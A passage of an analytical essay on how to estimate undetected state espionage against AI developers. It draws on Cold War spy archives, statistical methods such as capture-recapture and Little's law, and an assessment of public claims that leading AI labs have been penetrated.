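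No espionage prosecutions resulted directly from Elizabeth Bentley's accusations. President Truman apparently didn't know about Venona, the secret US project to decrypt Soviet cables, and his aides considered a campaign to discredit her. The cables eventually confirmed most of her account of Soviet espionage. The number of convictions was therefore a very poor measure of its accuracy, although an outsider in 1948 had good reason to be unsure.

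Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly made notes on foreign intelligence files for years and brought them to Britain in 1992. His notes cover several decades, whereas the Soviet cables that American codebreakers decrypted mostly date from the Second World War. The notes exposed Melita Norwood, a secretary at a British metals research association who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow and spied for more than 30 years. The British security service identified her in 1992, but the public did not learn of her until 1999, when she was 87, and prosecutors never charged her.

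Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist and former KGB officer, got permission in the 1990s to read KGB files for a book. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) covers nine of his notebooks and the Venona cables, so readers can look up a cover name in both. His notes identify Quantum as the physicist Boris Podolsky and Pers as Russell McNutt, an engineer who worked on the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. The NSA's history, reprinted in 2019, still describes Pers as unidentified.

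Vassiliev's notes also point to Laurence Duggan, an American diplomat, as "19", a source mentioned in a partly readable cable who had met Roosevelt and Churchill. Writers had earlier guessed much more prominent men. Some thought 19 was Harry Hopkins, one of Roosevelt's closest aides, and another suggested the exiled president of Czechoslovakia.

Outsiders can't compare the copied notes with the originals, which are still closed. Both men copied what seemed important to them, and Russian officials decided which files Vassiliev could see, so a person's absence from the notes is weak evidence of innocence. Agreement with Venona is a good check on the notes because the Americans had collected those cables half a century earlier. Capture-recapture methods can use the overlap between such sources to help estimate how many agents appear in none of them.

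### The Farewell documents

A closer precedent for the theft of AI technology is the Soviet collection of Western research in the 1970s. According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), the KGB set up a directorate for this purpose in 1970, with an operating arm called Line X.

*Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) reports that a few American officials suspected the programme, but nobody documented it until 1981. That year Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom the French code-named Farewell, began working for French intelligence. He photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents, which listed more than 200 Line X officers posted to the West.

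In 1985 the US government published a report on the wider Soviet effort. It said the military industries made more than 3,000 requests a year for Western technology and that collectors at least partly met about a third of them. Most of the documents the collectors obtained were unclassified, so much of this activity would not count as espionage if they took them openly.

The Farewell documents show that a state could run a huge programme of technology theft for about a decade while outsiders had little proof of it. Nobody can use them to calculate what share of the operations Western governments detected, because before 1981 those governments had suspicions but no count of the operations.

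### What East Germany's spies delivered

The most complete record of industrial espionage comes from East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi. Its foreign intelligence branch destroyed most of its paper files in 1990, but an electronic register of incoming material survived. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses the register's scientific and technical section, which lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Each entry gives the date, the source and keywords describing the contents.

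The two economists wanted to know whether all this spying had made East German industry more productive. Their method worked roughly as follows:

1. They assigned the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries where possible, which let them place about 152,000 of the items. About 100,000 of those concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.
2. For each industry, they estimated total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for the amounts of labour and capital used.
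3. They compared the items received over three years, relative to the industry's output, with the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three years.
4. They allowed for patent applications, the size of the gap at the start, lasting differences between industries and events that affected all industries in a given year.

East German industries that received more stolen information caught up with their West German counterparts faster, or fell behind more slowly. The Stasi might have targeted industries that were about to improve anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start, and again using the points at which informants stopped reporting. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects. The stolen information also had no apparent effect on the gap between West Germany and other Western countries,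 as expected if the East Germans kept it to themselves.

The final version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), estimates that East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower without the spying. For example, if East German industry was 35% as productive as West German industry, it would have been about 30% as productive without the spying. The 2017 version's estimate was equivalent to a fall of about 2%. The estimated benefit depends heavily on the economic model, even with an almost complete list of what the spies delivered.

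A list of arrests could not support this kind of study because it would contain only spies who were caught, usually without a full record of what they had sent or when. The Stasi register includes successful spies and shows which industries received little. Half of the informants in the register delivered four items or fewer, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344. The economic benefits came mainly from a relatively small number of high-quality items, so neither the number of spies nor the number of documents is a good measure of the damage.

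### What share of the spies did anyone detect?

The sources allow a few rough calculations. "Detected" means something different in each row, and the atomic sources are people in or close to the American bomb project.

| Group | Detected | Known total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans in Venona who were prosecuted | 6 to 12 | 349 | 2–3% |
| Americans in Venona identified, using Haynes and Klehr's total | About 150 | 349 | 43% |
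| Americans in Venona identified, using Benson and Phillips's total | 145 | About 245 | 59% |
| Atomic sources known to the public in 1951 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| The same, with two sources revealed later | 2 | 7 | 29% |

The last row adds George Koval, whom Russia honoured in 2007 for wartime spying at American atomic plants, and Oscar Seborer, a Los Alamos technician whom historians identified in 2019. As more spies become known, the share detected by 1951 falls.

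All of these shares are probably too high because nobody has read most of the cables, which presumably mention more agents. But the shares could be too low if some of the 349 weren't really agents, because the true total would then be smaller.

The Stasi study doesn't yield a detected share, because it doesn't report how many of the 2,968 informants Western authorities had caught by 1989.

### Do these ratios apply to AI companies?

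Estimates of total AI espionage based on Cold War ratios vary widely with the ratio used. Suppose a researcher had good evidence of three state agents inside AI companies. The total would be about five if these were 59% of all such agents, and about 175 if they were 1.7%, the share for the six prosecutions. Much of this range depends on whether the ratio counts identified spies or only prosecuted ones, and the researcher would have to make the same choice when counting the AI cases.

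The calculation also assumes that investigators today detect about the same share of spies. In the early 1940s the Soviet Union was an American ally, and as late as 1946 the White House met FBI warnings about Soviet spies with indifference and scepticism. Today the FBI treats Chinese theft of technology as a priority, and AI companies can record which files their staff open. Both suggest a higher detection rate for insiders, though Google didn't notice Linwei Ding's uploads for more than a year. But Venona depended on a rare Soviet mistake with one-time pads, and investigators can't count on China making a similar one.

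How a state recruits its spies also affects how many are detected. Soviet intelligence recruited many of its American agents through the Communist Party, and their networks overlapped so much that one defector could name dozens. Besides its own intelligence officers, China uses contractors such as i-Soon and rewards people who bring technology home on their own initiative, so a defector from one Chinese office might know nothing about most of these thefts. Spies from a third country might be detected at yet another rate.

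The Venona figures are shares of people, so they are weak evidence of what share of network intrusions anyone detects. In the 1940s a single agent, code-named Robert, supplied 56 rolls of film that a courier had to carry to Moscow. A hacker can now take more than that in minutes, from several companies, without recruiting anyone. Intrusions can leave logs, which photographing a document did not, but the hackers are usually beyond the reach of American police.

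The weakest assumption is that the services whose records came out are typical. Researchers have the Stasi register because East Germany collapsed, and the KGB notes because two men carried them abroad. Services that kept their secrets better may have had fewer of their spies caught, in which case the Cold War ratios would overstate how often spies are caught. But the KGB and the Stasi were unusually large and aggressive, so it would be equally wrong to assume that every other service hid as much.

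The record is incomplete even for the Soviet Union. In 1940 the New York office of Soviet military intelligence sent an estimated 992 messages to Moscow, about three times as many as the KGB's office there, and codebreakers could not read any of them. No comparable archive is public for China's Ministry of State Security. The closest is the i-Soon files, which cover a single contractor.

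## Estimating what has not been detected

Nobody has an archive like the Stasi register for thefts from today's AI companies, so researchers must estimate the hidden cases from evidence available now. Ecologists, epidemiologists and terrorism researchers have developed methods for estimating cases they have not observed. Each method depends on an assumption about the missing cases, and changing that assumption can change the estimate severalfold.

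### How many intruders are inside at once?

Dwell time is the time between an intrusion into a network and its discovery. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, and cover the break-ins it investigates. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median for cyber espionage was 122 days.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%, perhaps usually to demand money. Spies have no reason to announce themselves, so the more relevant figure for espionage may be the one that excludes the cases that attackers announced, in which outsiders account for about 40% of discoveries. Victims who learned from outsiders did so after a median of 25 days, compared with nine for those who found the evidence themselves, according to CSO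 Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026).

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a Google report, describes break-ins at American technology companies, law firms and other businesses by suspected Chinese hackers, who went unnoticed for 393 days on average. They used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM, which they installed on network appliances that can't run ordinary security software. In multiple cases they logged in to internal code stores with valid passwords and downloaded whole repositories. The report doesn't name the victims, so it isn't evidence that any of them developed AI.

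With such figures, one can use Little's law to estimate how many intrusions are in progress, by multiplying the number that begin each year by their mean duration in years. If hackers start ten intrusions a year and each lasts 393 days on average, about 11 are in progress at any moment (10 × 393/365).

*Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) applied the rule to another hidden activity. Kaplan found 35 plots between September 2001 and June 2011 and could roughly date the start of 30 of them. Those 30 amounted to 3.06 plots a year and lasted an estimated 0.74 years on average, so about 2.26 were in progress at a time. Including the other five raised this estimate to 2.64.

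Kaplan also counted the active plots on each date. The count fluctuated around the estimate for eight years, then fell towards zero because plots still running in June 2011 hadn't yet led to an arrest or attack. Databases of espionage cases undercount recent years for the same reason.

The rule requires the mean duration, but most published dwell times are medians. Suppose five intrusions last 5, 8, 14, 60 and 900 days. The median is 14 days and the mean is 197. At ten intrusions a year, an estimate based on the median would be that there is usually no intruder inside, while one based on the mean would be about five at any given time.

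A more serious problem is that dwell times come only from discovered intrusions. All of Kaplan's plots ended in an arrest or an attack, so the estimate leaves out plots that fizzled. A spy who copies the files and leaves unnoticed would be missing from the data in the same way, although the theft succeeded. In several BRICKSTORM cases, the program was already gone from the victim's machines and investigators found it only in old backups, so a victim without those backups might never have known about the intrusion.

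Suppose that each year victims discover ten intrusions, which have lasted an average of 393 days, and that another five begin that will last three years and end undiscovered. About 26 intrusions would be in progress at any time, including 15 that victims never discover, but an estimate based only on discovered cases would be 11.

Missing logs can make estimates of theft too low or too high. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, less than a quarter of the length of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, so investigators often couldn't tell how the hackers had got in. Mandiant warns that a victim who can't establish what an intruder took may have to assume and disclose the worst case. Some reported thefts may therefore be smaller than disclosed, or may not have happened.

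Changes in dwell time are ambiguous too. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days likely reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. But the median would also rise if defenders got better at finding year-old intrusions they used to miss.

Little's law also can't give the yearly number of intrusions, the figure most people want, because that number is one of its inputs.

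### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Biologists first used its basic formula to count fish in closed reservoirs, according to *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021).

Suppose the police know of 40 thefts from AI companies, a security firm knows of 30, and 12 are on both lists. The police know of 12 of the firm's 30 cases, or 40%. If the firm's cases are typical, the police also know of about 40% of all cases, so the total is about 40 / 0.4 = 100. The two lists together contain 58 different cases, which leaves about 42 that neither has recorded.

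The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other. It also assumes that both lists contain only genuine cases and that researchers can tell which cases appear on both. This table shows how the estimate changes when one of these assumptions fails.

| What goes wrong | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate | True total |
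|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| The second list copies eight more cases from the first | 40 | 38 | 20 | 76 | 100 |
| Victims on one list tend to avoid the other | 40 | 30 | 6 | 200 | 100 |
| Researchers miss four genuine matches | 40 | 30 | 8 | 150 | 100 |
| Researchers match four pairs of different cases | 40 | 30 | 16 | 75 | 100 |
| The first list adds ten break-ins by criminals as state thefts | 50 | 30 | 12 | 125 | 100 |
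| Another 100 thefts are too quiet for either list | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 200 |

Public databases of espionage borrow cases from one another, which increases the overlap between them and makes the lists seem more complete than they are. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, gives the general rule that estimates of the total are too low if a case on one list is more likely to reach the other, and too high if it is less likely. For example, a company that has already hired a security firm might see no need to call the FBI, which would make the estimate too high.

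With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some of these links. But *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that the usual corrections can still be seriously wrong when one source refers cases directly to another. Such referrals are routine in cybersecurity, since security firms tell the authorities about victims and the authorities tell companies about intruders.

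Matching is hard even when the lists contain names. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of deaths in Yemen, warns that common names and faulty memories could have led to errors in both directions. Lists of espionage cases often leave out the victim's name, and security companies use different names for the same hackers.

When the numbers are small, the method is sensitive to small errors. If one list has six thefts, another has five, and two thefts appear on both, the estimate is 15. If researchers decide that one of the two matches is a mistake, the estimate doubles to 30. With no matches, the formula gives no answer.

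Governments have relied on the method despite these problems. Britain's Home Office estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013, using lists that contained 2,744 people. Critics have questioned such estimates since the 1820s, when the statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave up a similar approach after a critic challenged its assumptions. Binette and Steorts describe a recent dispute over the slavery figures as almost an exact repeat of one in epidemiology in the 1990s.

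More data of the same kind can't settle the argument. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain that every estimate of a total that includes undetected cases depends on an untestable assumption about how the missing cases relate to the recorded ones. Two models can fit the recorded cases equally well and give totals that differ by any amount. Aleshin-Guendel et al. write that "no estimate of the population size should be produced" if researchers can't justify an assumption.

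### Counting ransomware attacks in the Netherlands

Researchers have used capture-recapture on real cyberattacks. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) combined three lists of attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022: 434 police reports, 69 cases from a company that helps victims recover, and 61 from websites where gangs publish stolen data. Removing duplicates left 477 attacks. The paper then compared six models that assumed different links between the lists.

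| Company size | Attacks on at least one list | Preferred estimate of the total | Lowest and highest of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 250 staff) | 57 | 138 | 129–226 |
| Medium (51–250 staff) | 88 | 219 | 199–362 |
| Small (up to 50 staff) | 332 | 2,705 | 1,083–12,310 |

The highest totals come from a model that differs from the preferred one only in allowing a direct link between police reports and the gangs' websites. One standard measure of fit slightly favours that model, and another slightly favours the preferred one. Meurs and colleagues consider the figure for small companies unreliable. When they left small companies out, the estimates for other companies were almost the same as in the preferred model, which is some reason to trust those estimates.

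They also concluded that their results agreed closely with a national business survey. That seems too generous, because the two sets of estimates for this small country differ by a factor of two or three. Their results imply that 1.3% of large companies and 0.6% of medium-sized ones suffered an attack each year, while the survey's averages were 3.2% and 1.9%. The range they use to show agreement appears to cover four years of hidden attacks, whereas the survey figures are for single years. The survey may have included failed attacks and indirect victims, which would explain part of the difference.

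AI espionage would be harder to count than ransomware attacks because spies try to go unnoticed, so many thefts may have almost no chance of appearing on any list of incidents. No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to estimate the number of thefts from AI companies.

### Testing the defenders

A red team is a group of security specialists who break into an organisation with its management's permission. Because the team knows exactly what it did, it can measure how much the defenders noticed, which no list of real break-ins can show.

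In 2022 a CISA red team broke into a large critical infrastructure organisation, moved between its sites and then deliberately tried to trigger a response. The organisation, whose security CISA considered mature, never noticed. In 2023 another CISA team went undetected inside a federal agency for about five months. Two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, and CISA probably publishes the exercises with the most to teach, which would tend to be those where the defenders missed the intrusion.

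Suppose an AI developer runs 20 such tests and its staff notice 8, a rate of 40%. If it also discovered 4 real intrusions in the same period, it might estimate that 10 occurred (4 / 0.4). But with only 20 tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%, so the total could be from about 6 to 21. That range assumes that real spies are as likely to be noticed as the red team. If they are half as likely, the central estimate doubles to 20.

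Real spies may well be harder to notice than red teams, which usually have weeks, while a spy can wait a year. A red team can't threaten an engineer's relatives or pay an employee to copy files, so its results are weak evidence about insiders. Tests also cover only the methods the team tries. The BRICKSTORM hackers sometimes copied a victim's virtual servers and read the copies without switching them on, so the security software on the copies never ran. A test that only attacked staff laptops would not show whether a company could notice this.

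Red-team tests can also underestimate the detection rate. Some start by giving the red team a foothold inside the network, and a good red team may be more skilled than the average hacker working for a state. The estimate of hidden intrusions would then be too high.

No AI developer appears to have published a detection rate from such tests. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming of AI systems second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. A common specification would make companies' results comparable.

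### Asking experts

When there are no usable counts, researchers can ask specialists for their best estimates. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the method to study how much AI helps attackers. Their procedure worked roughly as follows:

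1. They split the risk into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage.
2. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each part, with a range to show their uncertainty.
3. A facilitator led a discussion of the points where they disagreed most.
4. The experts gave a second round of estimates.
5. A computer repeatedly drew values at random from the experts' ranges and combined them into a spread of possible totals.

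The experts differed widely in how sure they were of their own ranges, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

The disagreement about quantities would be a serious problem in a similar study of theft from AI developers. Suppose one expert thinks that three state groups each make two serious attempts a year, and that each attempt has a 5% chance of success. Another thinks that ten groups each make ten attempts, each with a 20% chance. Neither estimate is absurd, but the first implies 0.3 successful thefts a year and the second implies 20.

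RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, the best-known expert work on this subject, identifies 38 ways to attack the weights and sorts attackers into five grades, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. It considers what each grade of attacker could do, but doesn't estimate how many are trying or have succeeded. The newer survey by Gekker and colleagues ranks priorities but doesn't estimate how likely it is that any developer has suffered a theft.

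Experts are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Experts in neighbouring fields have a mixed record. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, found that many were overconfident. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious.

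Both studies concerned events whose outcomes became known. A specialist who estimates a 60% chance that China has stolen a particular laboratory's weights may never find out whether it did. Nobody could then score the estimate, and the specialist couldn't learn from any mistake. No calibration scores appear to be public for estimates of undetected theft from AI companies. Researchers could test the same experts on questions whose answers will become known, such as how many AI companies will announce a theft next year, and give more weight to the estimates of those who do well. But skill at predicting announcements may not carry over to estimating undetected theft.

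### What does silence show?

If a company hasn't reported a breach, that is some evidence that it hasn't had one. The evidence is stronger the more likely the company would be to report a breach if it had one.

Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that a developer has suffered a breach at 30% and thinks that 90% of breaches go unreported. Out of 100 such developers, 30 would have had a breach, and 27 of those would not have reported it. The 70 without a breach would also have reported nothing, assuming that nobody reports a breach that didn't happen. Of the 97 developers with no report, 27, or about 28%, would have had a breach. The absence of a report therefore lowers the estimate by only about two percentage points.

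Strong monitoring makes a lack of reports better evidence that no espionage occurred, but only for people who would hear about what the monitoring found. The table uses a starting estimate of 30% throughout.

| Chance that the company detects a breach | Chance that it discloses a breach it has detected | Company's estimate after finding nothing | Outsider's estimate after hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
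| 20% | 50% | 26% | 28% |
| 90% | 10% | 4% | 28% |
| 90% | 90% | 4% | 8% |

A company with excellent monitoring can therefore have good reason to believe it is safe, while the public has almost no reason to believe so. Confidential reports give a regulator evidence closer to the company's own, provided the company files them.

The starting estimate of how likely a breach is matters much more than the absence of a report. If 90% of breaches go unreported, someone who starts at 5% ends at about 4.5%, and someone who starts at 80% ends at about 78%. They disagree almost as much as before, and each could cite the absence of a report as consistent with their view.

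It is a mistake to treat silence as a sign of the spies' skill, as some people do. Even if nobody could ever detect a breach, silence would leave the estimate at 30%. It could raise the estimate only if breached companies were more likely to stay silent than unbreached ones, which is impossible if unbreached companies, having nothing to report, always stay silent.

A lack of reported intrusions is weaker evidence that none occurred for the last few months than for earlier years. If a typical spy stays hidden for four months or more, as Mandiant's median suggests, most intrusions that began this autumn would still be undiscovered in December, even if the victims were willing to report them.

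### What a defensible range would need

A credible estimate of thefts from AI developers would have to specify what counts as a theft and which companies and years it covers. The total would be much larger if it included intruders who only reached a company's email or opened a file of model weights, as well as those who copied the file.

It would then need several kinds of data:

- confirmed incidents at several developers, including those they haven't disclosed, with a shared code for each incident so that researchers can match lists without naming the victim
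- a record of which sources passed cases to one another
- detection rates from repeated red-team tests, separately for intruders and insiders, and for attackers of different skill
- how long each developer keeps its logs, and which machines they cover
- some measure of how often investigators blame a state for a criminal's work, or a criminal for a state's

The last of these matters as much as the others because the methods mostly estimate how many intrusions or thefts took place, not who was behind them. If a study found that there had been 40 to 100 thefts and that states were responsible for between a fifth and a half of them, the number of state thefts could be from 8 to 50. A study that counted every hidden theft as espionage would overcount espionage even if its total number of thefts were correct.

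Confirmed cases set the lower end of an estimated range, but no method sets a firm upper end, because some thefts may have no chance of appearing on any list or setting off any alarm. If two methods gave very different totals, the range would have to cover both unless there was a good reason to reject one.

AI developers haven't made these data public, so a numerical range published in December 2026 would mainly reflect the assumptions behind it. A developer could still reduce the uncertainty about its own network without waiting for the others. It could keep logs for years instead of months, include the appliances its security software doesn't cover, and search its old backups for programs no longer on its machines.

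## Weighing claims that AI labs are already penetrated

Counts and estimates can't show whether spies are inside the leading American AI developers, but several people say they know or strongly suspect that spies are there. They include people who have worked at the labs, government advisers and technology investors. Many of their claims are guesses based on how easy it would be to get in, though a few describe actual thefts.

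### Who has said what

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sent a memo about the company's security to members of its board. He described the memo in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. That month he also published his wider argument in an essay series, *Situational Awareness*, which quotes the investor Marc Andreessen.

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises US agencies. They investigated security at the labs in coordination with the State Department and described their findings to The Washington Times (2024). The department said their assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Their second report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, most of them unnamed.

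Two sets of claims date from late 2026. In October the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported remarks by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher. In December the Financial Times reported on security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic on RAND's five-level scale, where level five is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says the reviews put both companies at or just below level three, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says both were below level three.

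In this table, CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Basis | Could happen or has happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Aschenbrenner, in the memo | Security was "egregiously insufficient" (his later description) | Worked at OpenAI | Could |
| By June 2024 | Andreessen | American labs are "fully penetrated" | "My own assumption" | Has |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, in the essay | "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" within 12 to 24 months | Knowledge of the labs' security | Forecast |
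| June 2024 | Edouard Harris | American work is "just being stolen on a routine basis" | Unnamed insiders | Has |
| April 2025 | Harris and Harris | Model weights "were being regularly stolen by nation-state actors" | Unnamed insiders, interviewed in 2022–2024 | Has |
| April 2025 | Harris and Harris | All the leading labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" | Interviews, including one with a former defence official | Has |
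| October 2026 | Coxon | 90% sure that Chinese spies are at OpenAI and Anthropic | No specific case reported | Has |
| December 2026 | Security reviewers | Both labs at or below level three of five | Reviews of the companies' security | Could |

There is much better evidence that spies could penetrate AI labs than that they have done so. Aschenbrenner saw OpenAI's security from the inside, and the reviews seem to support the general complaint that security is weak, at least for 2026.

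Reports that a lab has security flaws can easily be mistaken for proof that it has been penetrated. For example, Harris and Harris interviewed a former OpenAI researcher who knew of two flaws there. One reportedly gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off its servers unnoticed. The researcher said both went unfixed for months. Harris and Harris add that if they had heard about the flaws, the CCP probably had too. That is a guess, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that the CCP used either flaw.

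Readers could similarly misread a report by the security firm Recorded Future (2025), which calls China "almost certain to continue" using economic espionage and other means to advance its technology. That forecast is about whether China will keep trying and includes no estimate of how often it succeeds.

"Penetrated" is also vague. It could mean that one employee passes on office gossip, or that a foreign government has a copy of every model. Harris and Harris write that "we should assume" the Chinese government knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets. This is a sensible assumption for someone designing a secure facility, because it is safer to overestimate a spy than to underestimate one, but it isn't evidence that the government knows those secrets.

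### What the labs say

In their public replies, the labs mostly describe their security and don't say whether anyone has got in. In 2024 Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. When *Time* asked OpenAI about the two flaws, a spokesperson said the claims "appear outdated" (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). That suggests the flaws no longer exist, but it doesn't rule out that someone used them earlier.

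The companies have since tightened their security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Anthropic also told investors in a legal filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there. That first-hand statement deserves more weight than most, but it describes only attempts to get hired. A denial from any lab wouldn't settle much either, since a company can rule out only the break-ins it would have detected.

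Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why the company fired him in 2024. He told Patel that he first showed the memo to colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members and received an official warning from human resources. When OpenAI fired him, it said he had leaked a planning document, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He says the company also told him that it would have given him a warning instead of firing him if he had not already received one over the memo.

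OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that the alleged leak was to journalists, which doesn't match Aschenbrenner's description of the document. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked about his version for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

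Their timelines conflict too. According to CryptoSlate, Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board about it "before [Aschenbrenner] joined the company". That fits the forum breach of early 2023, because Aschenbrenner joined a team that OpenAI didn't announce until that July. Aschenbrenner may have been talking about a different incident that never became public, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

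The dispute is weak evidence either way about whether spies got in, since a company can fire someone whose warnings are correct. It may help explain why so few people with first-hand knowledge speak under their own names.

### Judging a claim without seeing the evidence

Outsiders can still ask whether the speaker saw something or only heard about it, how specific the claim is, whether anyone could check it, and whether an independent source has confirmed it. They can also ask what the speaker risked by making the claim and what the speaker gains if people believe it. The table applies these criteria to four of the claims. In the third, a former senior intelligence official told Harris and Harris that, in non-public cases, China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students.

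| Criterion | Aschenbrenner: OpenAI's security was poor | Lab insiders: states regularly stole weights | Former official: Google research reached Chinese students | Andreessen: labs are "fully penetrated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct knowledge | Yes | Unclear | Possibly | No |
| Specific | Fairly | No model, thief or date | Names the company, not the research | No |
| Checkable | By an auditor | Only by the labs or a government | Yes, if someone finds the research | No |
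| Cost to the speaker | A warning and perhaps a job | Some risk to their jobs | Some legal risk | Little |
| Interest in being believed | Little at the time | Unknown | Unknown | Invests in AI companies |
| Independent confirmation | Some, from later reviews | None public | None public | None public |

Aschenbrenner's incentives have changed. He says he turned down nearly $1 million in OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement restricting what he could say. Fortune (2025) reported that he later made his essay the investment thesis of a hedge fund. The fund came after the memo and doesn't show that he wrote either document for money, but he now profits if investors take his view of AI seriously.

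The former official's claim is the most promising of those about actual theft. If the research circulated widely among students, somebody should be able to find a copy and compare it with Google's files. A claim can do badly on these criteria and still be true, since an intelligence officer who has seen proof usually can't share it. Outsiders then have little reason to change their minds.

An arrest in October 2026 led to a much more specific allegation. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, identifies the suspect as Abdurahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who joined OpenAI in 2025. The authorities say he hid a recording device in a conference room. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought tickets to Saudi Arabia for his wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

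As of mid-October, prosecutors had not charged him with espionage, and the government had not said whether he was acting alone (*The Washington Post*, quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* reports that the FBI was later considering economic espionage charges because of concerns that he meant to offer secrets to Saudi Arabia. Such an offer would suggest that he acted on his own initiative more than on a government's orders. A conviction would show that an employee had bugged OpenAI's offices, but it would barely affect the claims about China.

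### When three claims count as one

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that spies have penetrated a lab, then hears a claim that is twice as likely to be made if they have as if they haven't. The odds rise from even to 2 to 1, or 67%. Two more independent claims of the same strength would raise them to 8 to 1, or 89%. But if all three speakers are repeating the same source, the estimate stays at 67%.

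The claims seem to overlap a good deal. Aschenbrenner quotes Andreessen, and Harris and Harris cite Aschenbrenner's essay. A researcher told Harris and Harris about a running joke that the researcher's lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably reading everything. Aschenbrenner makes almost the same joke in his essay, so they may well have been talking to each other. Harris and Harris's most quoted judgement, that the labs are "almost certainly" penetrated, closely matches the view of a single former defence official.

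News coverage also makes the claims look more numerous than they are. The OECD monitor's entry on AI data centres lists five articles, all about the Harris brothers' report. The theft mentioned in the entry is probably one the brothers described to *Time*. They said they had learned of one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from the AI data centre of an unnamed top US company.

If the second and third claims partly repeat the first, each might be only 1.2 times as likely to be made when spies have got in as when they haven't. The three claims together would then give odds of about 2.9 to 1, or a 74% probability, that spies have got in.

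Even a factor of two may be too high for a claim like Coxon's. Suppose 5,000 people have worked at the leading labs and one in 500 is convinced that there are spies, whether or not there are any. An interviewer could then find ten people who believe it. Hearing from one of them would be almost no evidence of spies, unless that person could say what they had seen.

### "We would have seen a Chinese copy"

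Edouard Harris told The Washington Times about a security official at one lab who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. The official had told an AI worker, who told an insider, who told Harris, so the official's original argument may have been better than the printed version.

As reported, the argument works only if all of these are true:

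1. The thieves took enough to build a similar model.
2. They had the chips, data and engineers to use it.
3. They had already had time to finish.
4. They would release the model instead of keeping it for a government's own use.
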